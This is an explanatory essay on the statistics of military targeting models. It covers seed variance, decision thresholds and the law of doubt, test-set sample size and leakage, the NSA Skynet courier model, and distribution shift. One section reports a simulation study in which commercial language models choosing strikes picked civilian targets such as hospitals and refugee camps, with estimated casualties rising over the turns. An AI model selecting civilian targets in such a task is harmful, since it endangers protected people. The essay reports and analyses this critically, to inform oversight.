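Even after developers have fixed the data and the objective, training can produce different models, just as two equations with three unknowns usually have infinitely many solutions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave differently on other data. Which one the developers get can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes, among other things, the model's starting values.

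This differs from the problem of misleading data. Suppose every military truck in the training data is green. If many images are too blurred to show a truck's shape, using colour raises the test score, and every well-trained copy of the model will rely on it. If the images are sharp, shape and colour work equally well, so one copy may rely on shape and another on colour, yet both score equally well on the test. Their performance will differ when the enemy's trucks are sand-coloured.

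D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated images, so developers could not have used the ordinary score to choose the copies that did best on pixelated images.

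A second experiment is closer to the situation of an army with a new camera. The same team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting values, and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Two copies that the team compared in detail had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. When an army uses a new camera, the meaning of an "85%" on an analyst's screen could therefore depend on the model's random starting values.

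The seed was a smaller danger than pixelation itself, which caused an average fall of 56 points, far more than the differences between copies. When the team changed only the brightness, the standard deviation was just 0.3 points.

Newer work has looked at individual cases, which matter more in targeting than averages do. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical image models. Their main experiments used 20 combinations of dataset and model type, with 50 copies of each. In 19 of the 20, statistical tests could not distinguish any copy from the best one. Yet the share of cases on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood cell images to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds. This is a strict measure, because a case counts even if only one copy in 50 disagrees. But the random seed used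 in training could still change the diagnosis of a patient in that group, and it could also change how a driver's vehicle is classified if it is near the boundary between two classes.

Developers usually keep the version of a model that scores best on a validation set, a separate portion of the data reserved for such choices. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this score was a poor predictor of performance on the test data, and that the version whose settings they had carefully tuned did no better than the rest. They suggest running several copies of the model and sending a person the cases on which the copies disagree. This catches arbitrary answers but misses errors that all the copies share, which also occurred in their experiments.

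### Varying many decisions at once

The random seed is only one of the arbitrary choices. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), which uses financial data, also counts data preparation, model type, validation method and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers. To see how these choices act together, researchers use a multiverse analysis, in which they repeat the whole process under every reasonable combination and look at the spread of results.

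Simson and colleagues did this for a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They varied nine decisions, including which features to use, whether to drop small groups from the training data, how to prepare age and income, which type of model to train and where to set the threshold. For each of the 61,440 combinations, they measured accuracy and a fairness gap, the largest difference between racial groups in recall or in the false positive rate. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. The fairness gap ranged from 0, no difference between groups, to 1, the largest possible. The gap correlated only weakly with accuracy, so selecting models by accuracy would have done little to control it.

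The most influential decision was how to divide the examples between training and test data, which many engineers would consider a technicality. It accounted for about 38% of the variation in the fairness gap on its own, and for another 31% in combination with the threshold. Very small groups may partly explain the extreme values, because one changed prediction in a group of three people moves a rate by 33 percentage points. The smallest group made up 0.01% of the data.

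Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, later criticised the method behind these percentages, which fits a second model to the results and then interprets that model. They built an example with three decisions, each with two options. Accuracy is five points higher when the first two choices match than when they differ, and the third choice always changes accuracy by four points. Changing either of the first two choices therefore always moves accuracy by five points, but it raises accuracy in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so the average effect is zero. The older method ranked the third decision as the most important. Their own method, which compares runs that differ in only one decision, correctly ranked the first two above it.

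The same thing happens with real data. Rewolinski and colleagues examined a much-studied analysis of whether people take hurricanes with female names less seriously. The choice of how to scale the damage figures had almost no effect by itself, but it was the third most important of seven choices once they included its combined effects with the others. An engineer who varies one design choice at a time can miss such effects.

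Some results are less fragile. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) repeated a published text-analysis study under many combinations of choices. The effects were mostly in the same direction as the original finding, and choices other than the algorithm made relatively little difference. All these studies used civilian data, so they cannot be used to estimate how much a targeting model's results would vary with such choices, but they give good reason to measure it.

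### Choosing between language models

An army that buys a commercial language model inherits thousands of design choices from the company that trained it. The main choice left to the buyer is which model to use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tests whether that choice affects the targets a model selects.

He placed three models, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, in the same simulated air conflict. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use ones such as a bridge or a port, and five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp. He ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

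| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | about two thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | about one third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | about one sixth |

These are totals for six countries, which together could take up to 252 actions per simulation. The number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only between Llama and Gemini. Simulations with Llama were significantly more likely to include at least one such strike than those with either of the other models. Dual-use strikes were much more common, at about 15 to 17 per simulation, and did not differ significantly between models.

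Drinkall also used historical attacks to estimate the expected number of civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A tester who asked each model only one question would not have seen that increase.

He cautions that the scenario, the instructions and the list of actions probably had a strong influence on the results, and that a list in which half the options are strikes may have encouraged aggression. He did not test other wordings or compare the models with human officers, and he used ordinary commercial versions instead of ones adapted for military work. The casualty figures are useful only for comparing models. For these reasons, 3.47 is not a reliable forecast of what Llama would recommend in a headquarters.

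The comparison between the models is stronger evidence, because all three received the same list and instructions. It supports his claim that choosing a model is partly a choice about legal and moral risk. The Pentagon may have changed that risk when it replaced Claude with other companies' models, even if the screens and procedures stayed the same.

### Where to put the threshold

For a trained classifier, the last choice is the decision threshold. If the scores are calibrated, it follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is a target, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the vehicle has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the vehicle is not a target. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is no worse when

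(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

and solving for *p* gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

Conversely, a threshold *t* implies that a false alarm is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. An officer who lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 goes from treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss to treating it as a quarter as bad, even if he doesn't think of it in those terms.

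Earlier choices can make this rule fail without anyone noticing. With the synthetic tanks, a vehicle that scored 0.9 had only a 16% chance of being a tank, so a threshold of 0.9 on the uncorrected scores would be far too low. With the weighted training objective, the same threshold would be too high. The objective already penalizes a false alarm nine times as heavily as a miss, so a threshold of 0.5 on the resulting scores is equivalent to a true probability of 90%. If a second team doesn't know this and applies a threshold of 0.9 to those scores, it will flag only vehicles whose probability of being a target is almost 99% or higher, and it will miss many targets.

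The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the model flags a vehicle. If an analyst examines every flagged vehicle carefully, a false alarm mainly takes up a few minutes of work, and a low threshold is sensible because it misses fewer real targets. If the analyst later stops examining them, a false alarm can also get people killed, and the same threshold is then much too low.

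### Who sets the costs

In principle, the commander and the political leadership decide, with legal advice, how to weigh false positives against missed targets, but people can set a threshold without stating that judgment. An engineer may leave it at 0.5 because that is the software's default. A developer may choose the value that gives the best combined score on the test data, and so treat that judgment as a statistical question. Users may also change the threshold themselves, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender.

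Workload is another common reason. Simson and colleagues observe that organisations often act on the top 10% or 25% of a ranked list because they don't have the capacity to act on more. Suppose a team can examine 50 vehicles a day and always takes the 50 with the highest scores. On a day with many targets, the fiftieth vehicle may score 0.95, which implies that a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. On a quiet day it may score 0.2, which implies that a false alarm is only a quarter as bad as a miss. The implied ratio changes with the number of targets on the road, even though the team's view of civilian life stays the same.

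### Doubt about civilian status

Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. This presumption does not depend on costs, so a commander cannot satisfy the law merely by choosing a high enough C_FP.

A threshold based on a cost ratio can be arbitrarily low. If missing a certain commander would be four times as bad as killing the wrong man, the formula gives a threshold of 0.2, which allows an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. Under the legal rule, a person's value as a target cannot reduce the evidence needed to establish that he is a lawful target. The attacker considers military advantage at a later step, when weighing it against the expected harm to civilians nearby.

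The formula also has only two outcomes, flag or do not flag, while the law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target. An attacker in doubt can wait, send another drone or ask another source. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) see these precautions as the part of the law that bias in such systems is especially likely to affect. A score also describes a group rather than an individual. Among people with a calibrated score of 0.9, about one in ten is not a target, and the score cannot be used to identify which one.

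A numerical threshold is easier to defend as a rule for which cases an analyst should review than as a rule for whom to attack. Defenders of thresholds can argue that every method of selecting targets makes mistakes, and that an army that refuses to state an acceptable error rate still accepts one in practice. That is a good reason to measure and record error rates, but it does not show that any particular rate settles the doubt about a particular person.

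### Keeping a record of the choices

A year after engineers build a model, it may be impossible to reconstruct why it behaves as it does. Engineers delete the versions they rejected and forget which random seeds they used, and the person who decided to leave out blurred images may have moved to another project. The unit using the model may also be unable to inspect the training data, because a vendor may treat it as a trade secret or an intelligence agency may classify the images.

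Many choices are also made outside the programme. Most of the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested were first trained on MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with classes such as apple, clock and suitcase. An army that builds on such a detector inherits decisions made without military targets in mind.

Reuse makes this worse. A model built to help analysts search hours of video may work well enough that another unit adopts it to nominate targets, keeping the low threshold and coarse classes that suited the search.

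Two kinds of document can preserve much of this information. A data sheet records who collected a dataset, where, when and with what equipment, who labelled it and under which instructions, and what they left out. A model card records a trained model's version, training data, intended and unsuitable uses, threshold, and test results for separate groups and conditions. The entries for the model that finds military trucks in drone video might look like this.

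| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Places and periods | Two training areas, March to June; no snow |
| Sensor | Colour camera, 300 to 900 metres above ground |
| Classes | Military truck, tank, car; civilian trucks not labelled |
| Synthetic images | 40% of all tank images; scores not corrected |
| Versions | 60 trained; the one with the best validation score kept |
| Threshold | 0.3, chosen to give about 200 flags a day |
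| Intended use | Search, with an analyst examining every box |

An officer who wants to use this model to nominate targets in January can see from the record, within a minute, that the snow, the civilian trucks and the threshold are problems. The record also helps engineers who want to undo a choice, since they can't relabel the civilian trucks or correct the scores unless they know they need to.

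Developers usually write these documents themselves and have an interest in a favourable account. A card goes out of date when the model changes, unless somebody updates it. The documents can include only the choices that developers recognised as choices, and an engineer who left the threshold at 0.5 may not have recognised that as one. Even a complete card does not help an analyst whose screen shows only a yellow box and none of the card's information.

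## What a test set can and cannot show

A model card may report that a model classified 90% of its test vehicles correctly. Suppose every label in the test was right, and the road where the army uses the model has the same vehicles, weather and camera as the test footage. The model may still do noticeably worse than 90% on that road, because a test covers a limited number of vehicles and engineers can make it too easy without realising. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, most of the mistakes may fall on one kind of civilian.

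### Sample size

If a model gets 90 of 100 vehicles right, another 100 vehicles from the same road would probably give a slightly different score. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. They calculate the range by a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true value about 95% of the time. A common version, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

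where p is the measured share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96.

| Correct answers | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

To halve the width of the interval, testers need about four times as many cases.

The uncertainty in a measure depends on the number of cases used to calculate it, which is often much smaller than the test set. The model that flagged 16 of 20 targets in a set of 100 vehicles had a recall of 80%, but recall is calculated only from the 20 targets, so its interval runs from 58% to 92%. Its precision of 67% is calculated from the 24 vehicles it flagged and has an interval from 47% to 82%. Adding 10,000 civilian cars to the test would not narrow the interval for recall.

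Small tests are also poor at showing which of two models is better. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 images right and model B gets 93 of the same 100, and they differ on nine images, of which B gets six right and A gets three. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time, as it would in nine coin tosses. This result therefore gives a programme office little reason to choose B over A.

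### No errors so far

A perfect score also has an interval. If a model's true error rate is e, the chance that it makes no mistake in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

If a test produces no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about three divided by the number of cases, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the true error rate may still be 1%. To support a claim of less than one error in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one.

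Rare classes seldom come close to these numbers. A test set might contain only twelve ambulances, which the laws of war protect. If the model recognises all twelve, a tester might report 100% accuracy on ambulances, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 22% on the error rate. The approximation gives 25% because it is less accurate for small samples. A unit whose drones film 50 ambulances in a month could therefore have a model that gets eleven of them wrong. The model may be much better than that, but twelve ambulances are too few to show it.

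### Frames from the same video

These formulas assume that each case is independent. Consecutive frames from a drone video are not, because they show the same truck from almost the same angle in the same light. If the model gets one frame wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation r between the results on two frames from the same video. It is 0 if a mistake on one frame makes a mistake on another no more likely, and 1 if the model always gets all the frames of a video right or all of them wrong. With m frames per video, testers divide the total number of frames by

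1 + (m − 1)r.

If a test set has 10,000 frames, 100 from each of 100 videos, and the correlation between frames from the same video is 0.5, the number of frames must be divided by 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The frames therefore carry about as much information as 198 independent ones. A score of 90% then has an interval of about 85% to 93%, compared with 89.4% to 90.6% for 10,000 independent frames.

Extracting more frames from the same videos hardly helps. With 1,000 frames per video, the total rises to 100,000, but the equivalent number of independent frames rises only from 198 to 200. Filming more videos helps more, since 200 videos with 50 frames each also make 10,000 frames but are equivalent to about 392 independent ones.

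Testers can estimate r from the results, or avoid the formula by resampling whole videos. To resample, they draw 100 videos at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

Videos can be related too, if a drone filmed them on the same day or at the same site. The 3,316 military frames that Liezenga and colleagues used came from two sites, so they are closer to a sample of two when used to support a claim about military sites in general.

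### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model during training. An ordinary random split of the frames can cause it. If engineers shuffle the 10,000 frames and put 20% in the test set, almost certainly every one of the 100 videos will have frames in both sets. The model can then do well on a test frame by matching the farmyard behind the truck to labeled training frames from the same video.

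Suppose the model gets 98% of frames right in videos it has partly seen and 80% in new videos. A random division of frames gives a test score of 98%. If the engineers instead assign each whole video to one set or the other, the score is 80%, which is the figure an army needs, because every video in a war will be new. More generally, if a share L of the test cases has close relatives in the training data,

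measured accuracy = L × (accuracy on familiar cases) + (1 − L) × (accuracy on new cases).

With half the test cases affected, this model would score 89%.

Leakage can also enter through the features. Once an intelligence service suspects someone, it usually collects more of his calls, so a model trained on past suspects may learn that a person with a large file is a member. It will do well on a test made up of other past suspects and ordinary people. But in use, the service wants to find members it has not yet noticed, whose files are small. To prevent this leakage, the engineers have to restrict each file to what the service held before it began to suspect the person, even if they have already split the data by person.

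An army that builds on a downloaded model cannot easily check what the original developer trained it on, so it is safer to test on unpublished footage, as Liezenga and colleagues did.

### Using one test set many times

A test set also loses value when developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team trains 60 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 100 vehicles. Some will score above 90% by chance. If their errors are independent, the best of the 60 will score about 96% on average. The team will keep that version and report 96%, but it will get only 90% of new vehicles right. With 1,000 test vehicles, the best score would average about 92%. This example somewhat overstates the effect, because versions trained on the same data tend to get the same vehicles right.

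Developers can also adapt a model to a test set without training on it. They look at the vehicles the model got wrong, change the training data to correct those errors, and run the test again. After ten rounds, the model may do well on those vehicles without having improved on similar ones. The same can happen if an army repeatedly gives bidders their scores on one test set and lets them resubmit.

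The usual protection is to make all choices on validation data and run the final test once, on examples the developers have never seen. Someone outside the development team should hold those examples, and the army needs new ones after a few uses. This is hard for rare targets, because a few dozen images may be all that anyone has.

### Precision when targets are rare

Testers often make half of a test set targets, because a set with the real proportion would contain very few. This is a sensible way to measure recall, but it overstates the precision the model will have in use. A model with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of about 95% on such a set. If only 1 in 100 of the objects it classifies in use were targets, the same rates would give a precision of about 15%.

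| Targets among 10,000 vehicles | Targets flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Only the base rate differs between the rows. A flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a target by recall divided by the false positive rate. Here that is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

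Reaching 90% precision at that base rate, with the same recall, would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%. By the rule of three, testers would need to run the model on around 3,000 independent non-targets without a single false alarm to support a claim that the rate is that low.

An army seldom knows the base rate well either. Suppose analysts check 500 random vehicles on a road and find five targets. The base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.3%, which would put this model's precision between about 7% and 30%. Testers can still give a commander useful figures by reporting recall and the false positive rate, then calculating precision for several possible base rates.

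### Skynet's seven couriers

Small samples, leakage and low base rates all arise in one of the few military or intelligence tests of a person-scoring model that the public can examine. *SKYNET* (The Intercept, 2015) is a set of 20 slides by a US National Security Agency (NSA) team, dated June 2012. The team wanted to find couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders by looking for phones that people used in similar ways. It used 80 features of calls and travel to score about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

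The team had seven known courier phones. It left out each one in turn, trained the model on the other six, and checked how highly the model scored the one left out. For comparison, it used 100,000 random phones, which it assumed were not targets. That assumption was fairly safe, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones had belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would have included only about two of them.

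The first detector compared each phone with the couriers' average profile. In early experiments its equal error rate was 10–20%, meaning it could be set to miss 10–20% of couriers while wrongly flagging the same percentage of other people. The team then limited the non-targets to phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence allies, and performance became "much worse". The first score was presumably better partly because the earlier non-targets were easier to tell apart from couriers.

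The team next tried a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It also added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The results table in the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) gives these figures:

| Method | False alarm rate with half the couriers missed | Tasked phones in the top 500 | Tasked phones in the top 100 |
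|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

"Tasked" phones were ones the agency had already selected for surveillance. Finding 21 of them when chance would give fewer than one is good evidence that the ranking picked up a real pattern. But the agency could have tasked a phone for reasons other than couriering. Nothing in the slides shows that the team removed the training phones from the 55 million before counting, and some of the numbers taken from intelligence reports may well have been tasked. If those phones were left in, the 21 could include some that were used to train the model.

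The error rates are imprecise because the test set included only seven couriers. Half of seven means three or four, and if the model found four, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 25% to 84%. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because it depends on the score of the middle courier. Of the 100,000 random phones, 180 (0.18%) scored higher than that courier, but a different seven couriers could have had a very different middle score. Testing more random phones would not reduce this uncertainty. The seven couriers also may not have been independent, since they all served the same leadership.

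One or two couriers could strongly affect the team's other measure, the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a courier in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The first random forest had a mean of 1/9.9. One courier in second place and another in fifth would produce nearly that average even if the other five were thousands of places down, so it doesn't mean that a typical courier came about tenth. Adding the phones from reports cut the false alarm rate to less than a twentieth of what it had been but worsened the mean reciprocal rank to 1/14, and with only seven couriers it's hard to know which change to believe.

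### Ball's criticism and Robbins's reply

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test in comments to the news site Ars Technica. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objections that there were very few known terrorists to train and test a model on, and that the assessment was worthless if the agency had used the same records for training and testing. He was milder in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, where he called random forests a good method but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

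His objection about reusing records doesn't apply to the couriers, because the team held each one out. It may apply to the other phones. The slides mention 100,000 random phones in training and 100,000 in the test but don't make clear whether they were the same ones. A random forest can come close to memorising its training data, so if they were the same, many would have received low scores because their training records were labelled as non-targets. The real false alarm rate would then be higher than the measured one. His point about sample size holds in either case.

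Popular Science calculated that a false alarm rate of 0.18% among 55 million phones would mean about 99,000 false positives. At 0.008%, the number would be 4,400. Nobody knows how many couriers there were, but suppose there were 1,000 and the model flagged half of them. Precision would be about 0.5% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one. With only 100 couriers, precision would be about 1% even at the lower rate.

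These calculations assume a threshold that the NSA may never have used. The team reported on the top 500 and top 100 phones and called its findings preliminary. A list of 500 mostly wrong leads can still be useful if analysts investigate each one.

In the Guardian in 2016, Martin Robbins disputed the accounts in Ars Technica and The Intercept. He questioned whether and how anyone had used Skynet's results to choose targets, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. The Just Security article considers it much more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources available to analysts and commanders. It also argues that there is no particular legal reason to treat such analysis differently from an informant's report, which can be wrong too, and that the important question is how much weight people gave it. A second presentation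 among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists the courier models alongside simpler indicators, such as frequent changes of SIM card or handset, which is consistent with the models being one source among several.

One of the phones the team singled out probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. It had the highest score among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide describes him as both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera, so the team may have taken his high score as a success. Zaidan denied any association with al-Qaeda and sued the US government, claiming that Skynet had put him on a list of people to be killed.

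The US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claim in *Zaidan v. Trump* in 2018. The court accepted for the purposes of the ruling that his name was on a Skynet list, but called the inference that he was also on a kill list "mere speculation presented as a fact". Zaidan had not alleged that anyone on the Skynet list had been the target of a strike. The judge was deciding whether he had alleged enough to bring the case, and allowed that a correlation between the two lists was possible. There is thus no public proof that Skynet's output led directly to a strike, but the ruling does not establish that it never contributed to one.

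### Results for separate groups

The NSA's random phones also gave only one false alarm rate for everybody, a limitation that a larger sample would not have removed. A journalist who travels to meet militants will look more like a courier than a shopkeeper who stays in Lahore does. A random sample of Pakistani phones would contain very few such journalists, so the model could flag every one of them and its overall false alarm rate would barely change.

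The same thing can happen with vehicles. In this invented test, all 10,000 vehicles are civilian.

| Vehicle | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Farm truck | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Ambulance | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The overall rate of 2% mostly reflects private cars. Suppose developers retrain the model and it now flags only 45 cars but 60 ambulances. The overall rate falls from 2% to 1.85%, so a team that watched only that rate would release the new version, even though the rate for ambulances has doubled to 30%.

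The ICRC warns that biased outputs can put particular civilians at greater risk, including people of a certain age and gender, people with disabilities, and police officers and others who carry weapons legitimately. Public measurements of such effects in targeting are hard to find. A civilian comparison comes from face recognition, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found high false positive rates that depended on ethnicity, in a 2019 study cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. That result doesn't show how large the effect would be in a model that scores phone records or finds trucks, but it is a reason to check such models for bias.

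To break down results by group, testers need to know which group each case belongs to. An annotator can label a vehicle "ambulance" or "farm truck", but for people, somebody has to establish that a phone belongs to a journalist, an aid worker or a taxi driver. An intelligence service may have few confirmed examples of any of them. Just Security raised a similar concern about the imbalance between the resources for identifying targets and those for verifying civilian status.

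Testers then need enough cases in each group. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, they need 300 cases with no errors. If conditions matter as well, five kinds of vehicle, three seasons, day and night, and two cameras make 60 combinations, which require 18,000 independent examples at 300 cases each. For some combinations, such as an ambulance at night in snow, there may be no footage.

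Random sampling is an inefficient way to fill these gaps, so testers can deliberately collect more examples of the rare groups, but they must then correct the overall score. If ambulances make up 20% of the test set but 2% of vehicles on the road, their results should count for 2% of that score. Testers can also use a statistical model to estimate performance on combinations with few or no examples, such as ambulances at night. The model might assume, for instance, that darkness makes recognition harder by a similar amount for every vehicle. The estimate is reliable only if that assumption holds, and an ambulance's flashing roof light could easily make it false.

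With 60 results, some will also look good or bad by chance. If testers calculate a 95% interval for each, they should expect about three of the 60 intervals to miss the true value. A surprising result for one group is therefore a reason to collect more examples of that group before drawing a conclusion. For combinations with almost no examples, "not tested" is a more accurate entry in the model card than a percentage.

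## Why accuracy changes between the test and the conflict

If testers film several hundred ambulances at night in snow, keep all the frames of each video in the same data split and run the final test only once, their accuracy figures will hold for the places, cameras and months in which they filmed. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which vehicles they filmed on those roads, but not for differences between those roads and others.

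In a war, forces soon move to a new region with different roads, the season changes, a unit gets a new drone, and civilians flee in whatever vehicles they can find. These changes cause distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it processes in use. How much accuracy falls depends on what has changed.

### Changed inputs, changed mix, changed meaning

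Let x be the model's input, such as an image, and y the true answer, such as the type of vehicle in the image.

Often the input images change, for example because snow covers the trucks or a new drone films them from straight overhead. The frequency of each kind of image, p(x), is then different, but the probability of each answer for a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The model has to classify images unlike those it learned from.

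The mix of vehicle types, p(y), can change while the appearance of each type, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, after an army withdraws its tanks from an area, most of the traffic may be farm trucks. Precision then falls because targets are rarer, as in the base-rate calculation for the road with few targets. The false positive rate can also change if the mix of civilian vehicles does. If a model wrongly flags 1% of cars and 10% of farm trucks, it flags 1.9% of civilian traffic on a road with nine cars to every truck, and 5.5% on a road with equal numbers of each.

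In a concept shift, the same visual cue becomes a stronger or weaker sign that an object is military. Suppose a region has 100 green six-wheeled trucks, 95 of which belong to the army, and a well-calibrated model gives each one a score of 95%. Farmers and aid agencies then buy another 100 army-surplus trucks of the same type. The model still gives each truck 95%, but only 95 of the 200 are now military, or 47.5%. The images are as sharp and familiar as before, so a better camera or more footage from before the sale would not help. The engineers need new labels or other evidence, such as where the trucks park at night.

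Engineers who know the new mix can often correct the scores by calculation, as with the synthetic tanks, but they need new images to correct for snow and new labels to correct for the surplus trucks. In practice, they may see only that accuracy has fallen.

A commercial case shows how two of these changes can occur together. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that an American online retailer used to predict which new customers would stop buying. The developers trained it on customers from before the company's first "buy one, get two free" promotion and used it on customers who came afterwards. The later customers differed from the earlier ones, which changed the model's inputs. The link between discounts and leaving also reversed. Customers offered large discounts by email were more likely to leave before the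 promotion, but less likely to leave after it. The probability that the model scored a random customer who left above a random customer who stayed fell from 0.729 to 0.676. Because both changes happened at once, this modest drop does not show how much each contributed.

The retailer had to wait months to see which customers came back before it could measure the drop in accuracy, but an army may never learn whether the people in a vehicle it struck were fighters.

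### Weighting the test errors

If the meaning of the inputs has not changed, a short identity connects the error in a test with the error in the field. Let e(x) be the model's error rate on inputs of kind x. The field error is the sum of e(x) over all kinds of input, each multiplied by its share of the field data. Multiplying and dividing by its share of the test data gives

field error = Σ p_field(x) × e(x) = Σ p_test(x) × w(x) × e(x), where w(x) = p_field(x) / p_test(x).

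The weight w(x) is the frequency of input x in the field divided by its frequency in the test. If hazy images are five times as common in the field as in the test, each mistake on a hazy test image counts five times.

In this invented example, the test error is 5%.

| Condition | Share of test | Error in test | Share of field | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 3% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Haze | 20% | 13% | 50% | 2.5 |
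| Snow | 0% | not measured | 20% | undefined |

Clear and hazy images contribute 0.9 and 6.5 percentage points to the field error, or 7.4 together. Snow makes up 20% of field images but none of the test images, so its weight would be 20% divided by zero, which is undefined. Snow could add between 0 and 20 points, so the field error is between 7.4% and 27.4%. Narrowing that range requires filming trucks in snow or assuming that snow resembles a condition already tested, because additional clear images or a better formula would not supply the missing error rate.

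Having only a few test images of a condition is nearly as bad as having none. If 10 of 1,000 test images show snow and half the field images do, each snow image in the test gets a weight of 50, and those ten images account for half the weight in the estimate. If the model gets two of them wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate in snow runs from 6% to 51%.

The identity also assumes that "haze" means the same thing in the test and the field. If the test haze was morning mist and the field haze is smoke from burning oil, the 13% may not apply. Nobody knows the field shares before a war, so testers need other ways to estimate field error.

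An average can hide how uneven the errors are. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on familiar inputs and 50% accurate on the unfamiliar 30%. Its overall accuracy is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%.

Unfamiliar inputs tend to come together, because it snows on some days and not on others. A commander might accept an average accuracy of 81.5%, but the model is 95% accurate on most days and 50% accurate on the rest, and may not be 81.5% accurate on any single day.

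### A US Air Force test and Maven's accuracy

The best-known military example is a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described in 2021. The news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recogniser first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", yet reported 90% confidence. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

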